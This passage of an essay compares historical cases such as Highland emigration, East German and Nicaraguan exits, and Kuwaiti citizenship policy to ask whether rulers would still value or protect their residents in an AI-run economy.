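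| Swedish farmhands | Labour, conscripts | Little | Allowed | Yes | Higher wages, perhaps stronger unions |
| Cubans | Labour, doctors' earnings, remittances | Food, unrest | Blocked, with sudden openings | The United States, less and less | Shortages, same ruling party |
| Venezuelans | Oil skills, little tax from most | Subsidised food | Allowed | Neighbours let them in | Repression |
| East Germans | Labour, proof of the system's worth | Pensions, policing of critics | Blocked, with some released or sold | Yes | Tight control until 1989 |
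| Soviet defectors | Work, secrets, appearance of consent | Little | Blocked | Yes, if useful or well known | Guarded borders |
| Koreans in Japan | Little | Poor relief | Encouraged | North Korea, from 1958 | Slow gains in status |
| Chinese AI specialists | Research, secrets | High pay, laboratories | Blocked for some | Yes | No known effect |

### Value and cost in the Highlands

Most rulers who gained from people's work tried to keep them, while most who mainly paid for them were glad to see them go. Sweden fits only partly, since employers wanted the farmhands but the state never stopped them from leaving. These countries differ in too many other ways for the pattern to prove much. The Highlands come closer to a test, because tenants on the same land lost their value to landlords within a generation.

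According to Cameron (1971), *A study of the factors that assisted and directed Scottish emigration*, the chief of the MacLeods tried to stop a ship that was taking on emigrants on Skye in 1811, and suggested calling out the militia. The ship was breaking customs rules, but Cameron thinks MacLeod's main concern was probably to keep his tenants. In the famine of the 1840s, MacLeod's son spent so much on feeding the people of Skye that he went bankrupt and became a clerk in London. He then joined the committee of the society that was sending Highlanders to Australia.

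Many other estates changed hands after 1815, and the new owners were generally unwilling to support a growing number of poor tenants. This explains some of the change in landlords' attitudes. But long-established owners had begun to complain much earlier. In 1817, after a failed harvest, the owners of the islands from Harris to Barra asked the government for a loan to buy food and wrote of a "great surplus population".

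Landlords stopped opposing emigration well before they were willing to pay for it. In 1826 Sir Hugh Innes, who owned much of Lochalsh, told a parliamentary committee that landlords there were unlikely to help their tenants emigrate, though he wanted the government to do so. By 1841 several witnesses said that landlords would pay a third of the cost. Landlords had paid for some of the relief during the famine of 1836 and 1837, and later in the 1840s they also had reason to fear a law that would make them support able-bodied people without work. This suggests that landlords became indifferent to tenants leaving when the tenants lost their value, and paid them to go only when supporting them became expensive.

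Local conditions may have mattered more than the new theories of overpopulation, which are a rival explanation for the landlords' behaviour. Those theories were certainly influential, but they would have reached south-west Argyll too, where several owners still opposed emigration in 1841. Cameron suggests that this area had already lost many people to the Lowlands, which could explain the difference.

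The Earl of Selkirk, who organised Highland settlements in Canada, doubted that landlords had ever opposed emigration mainly for money. In a chapter reproduced in Electric Scotland's *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands*, he put more weight on their hurt feelings and their old pride in having many followers. He thought a crowded estate saved its owner perhaps 10 to 15 shillings on each ton of kelp, which was only about 4% to 6% of the profit by estate manager John Bowie's figures. Selkirk had an interest in making his opponents look irrational. But if he was partly right, much of the tenants' value to a landlord before 1815 was the pride he took in having them, and that pride gave way once keeping them became expensive.

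### Where politics explains more than money

Money explains little of what Kuwait, Nicaragua and Belarus did. According to Al-Monitor, Kuwait is trying to attract wealthy foreigners while taking citizenship from its own people. A rich foreigner with a residence permit can invest as much as a rich citizen but has no claim to a vote or to membership of the nation. Kuwait's rulers therefore seem to care more about who belongs to the nation than about who lives in the country.

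Venezuela and Cuba have charged their emigrants for passports, whereas Nicaragua often refuses to issue them and so forgoes the fees. Largaespada (2026), in *El 97.5% de los trámites consulares de nicaragüenses en el exilio*, reports on a study of exiles in five countries. Of the consular requests it examined, 97.5% got no favourable answer, and 24% of the exiles said the government had stopped them from returning. The study can't be used to estimate the refusal rate for all Nicaraguans abroad, but a government that wanted money from its exiles would be unlikely to treat them this way.

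The 25 prisoners Belarus sent to Lithuania in September included musicians from the group Tor Band (Human Rights Watch, *Twenty-Five Political Prisoners Released, Deported from Belarus*, 2026). The government had no financial reason to expel these musicians.

Rulers usually had financial reasons for how they treated large groups, such as crofters or paupers, and political reasons for singling out individuals. Kuwait is an exception, because it treated tens of thousands of people according to a political idea of who belongs, and its oil income meant that doing so cost it little. An AI-run economy could similarly lower the cost to any government of acting on its dislike of some residents, whatever the reason for that dislike.

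### Rescue, better treatment and a new government

Leaving can rescue the person who goes, improve the treatment of people who stay, or help to change the government.

Rescue is the most common result, because it needs no concession from the government left behind. The Kenmare paupers, the Cuban rafters and the Belarusian prisoners all escaped something worse, although many of the Koreans who sailed from Japan did not. But rescue lasts only as long as the receiving state lets people stay. Jurist's *US authorities detain Nicaraguan political exiles stripped of citizenship* (2026) reports that the United States, which took in the 222 prisoners Nicaragua expelled in 2023, has since detained at least eight Nicaraguan exiles, five of whom appeared to still be in detention in October.

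The 135 Nicaraguan prisoners flown to Guatemala in 2024 also ended up in different situations. *Exiled in Guatemala, Stateless Nicaraguans Live in Misery* (Barrera, 2026) reports that at least 77 entered the United States. According to a lawyer for the group, American officials refused another 39 because of supposed crimes, such as terrorism, that the Nicaraguan government had invented. At least 24 of the 135 are still in Guatemala, where many have no work and some have no papers except a passport that Nicaragua has cancelled.

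In fewer cases, departures improved the treatment of those who stayed. Before 1815, the Duke of Gordon and some other Highland landlords lowered rents to keep their tenants, according to Cameron. In 1817 the Earl of Breadalbane cut his rents by 20% to 25%, around the time that 450 people on his estates asked the government to help them go to Canada. Farming was in a slump, so he might have had to cut them anyway. The economist Gunnar Myrdal thought in 1944 that large-scale black emigration from the American South was one of the surest ways to make white southerners more considerate towards those who remained. Karadja and Prawitz quote him in the 2016 draft of *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, their study of Sweden.

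In all these places, including Sweden, landowners or employers needed the labour of the people who stayed. Where rulers gained little from their residents, no case clearly shows that departures improved the treatment of those who stayed.

Sweden also suggests how such gains could survive after people can no longer leave. American immigration quotas ended the mass emigration in the 1920s, but Karadja and Prawitz found that places with more past emigration still had more members in the labour movement until at least 1940. If their disputed results are right, Swedes used the threat of leaving to build unions and win votes, and kept both after the threat was gone.

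Exit helped bring down a government only in East Germany, where it combined with protest and the loss of Soviet support. In Moldova it contributed to an election defeat. The governments of Cuba, Nicaragua and Belarus have survived the departures, and American forces, not emigrants, removed Maduro. Expulsions can also help a ruler. Lukashenko won relief from sanctions by releasing prisoners. The exiled opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the aim should be to empty the prisons rather than restore his government's respectability.

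### Reasons other than revenue

Governments have had other reasons to want people or to treat them well. The table ranks five of these reasons by how many people each covered and how long it lasted. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured these motives on a common scale.

| Motive | Whom it covered | How long it lasted | Likely effect of an AI-run economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that reward numbers | Everyone a census counts, about 331 million people in the American states in 2020 | Since 1790 in the United States | Little change |
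| Fear of disorder | People able to organise or riot | As long as repression is risky | Perhaps stronger at first, then much weaker |
| Legitimacy | East Germany's 16 million people as a whole, and several hundred thousand refugees elsewhere | About forty years | Little change, perhaps stronger |
| Rivalry | A few thousand specialists, and conscripts | Until a specialist's knowledge is out of date or a war ends | Stronger for a few people, then weaker |
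| Prestige | Athletes and other famous people | Until their fame fades | Little change, but cheaper to satisfy |

Rules that reward governments for having more residents come first because they cover people whom no politician would otherwise want. A state's seats in the House of Representatives depend on how many residents it has, not on what they earn, so AI would not remove the state's incentive to keep them. But the incentive is weak, and no authority could enforce such a rule on all countries.

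A government's fear of disorder can protect almost anyone, including people who pay no tax. But it can protect a crowd while endangering the crowd's leaders, as in Nicaragua and Belarus. If AI put many people out of work before it replaced the police, governments would have more reason to fear unrest at first, and much less once machines did the policing.

Governments seeking legitimacy need an audience that is still choosing between political systems. AI would not remove the desire for legitimacy, and rival AI-rich states might compete to show that people live better under their system. A few thousand well-treated newcomers might be enough to show this, as the first Hungarian refugees were for the United States in 1956.

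Rivalry between states gave governments a reason to value far more people when armies needed conscripts. Autonomous weapons would reduce that need. Specialists who build AI may become more valuable until AI can do their work, but their value also gives their governments a reason to stop them from leaving.

Prestige comes last because the modern examples involve so few people. Highland chiefs once took pride in having thousands of followers, and Selkirk knew of a few landlords who knowingly gave up income to keep theirs, but most were less willing to do so. A ruler with a large AI income could more easily afford that kind of pride, but the residents would then depend on him continuing to feel it.

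### The limits of the comparison

These cases are few and were not chosen at random. People remember them because someone built a wall, hired ships or emptied a prison. When the threat of people leaving does restrain a government, there may be no protest or departure to record, so the cases could understate how often this happens.

The cases probably also make escape look easier than it would be if nobody needed human labour. Employers in New York paid wages to Lansdowne's paupers, Australian farmers hired British convicts, and North Korea wanted Koreans from Japan partly as workers. Even a Kuwaiti who brings the treasury nothing could earn a living in another country that gave her a visa. In every case, the people one ruler could do without still had economic value elsewhere, so none of the cases involves a whole population whose work was worth nothing to anyone.
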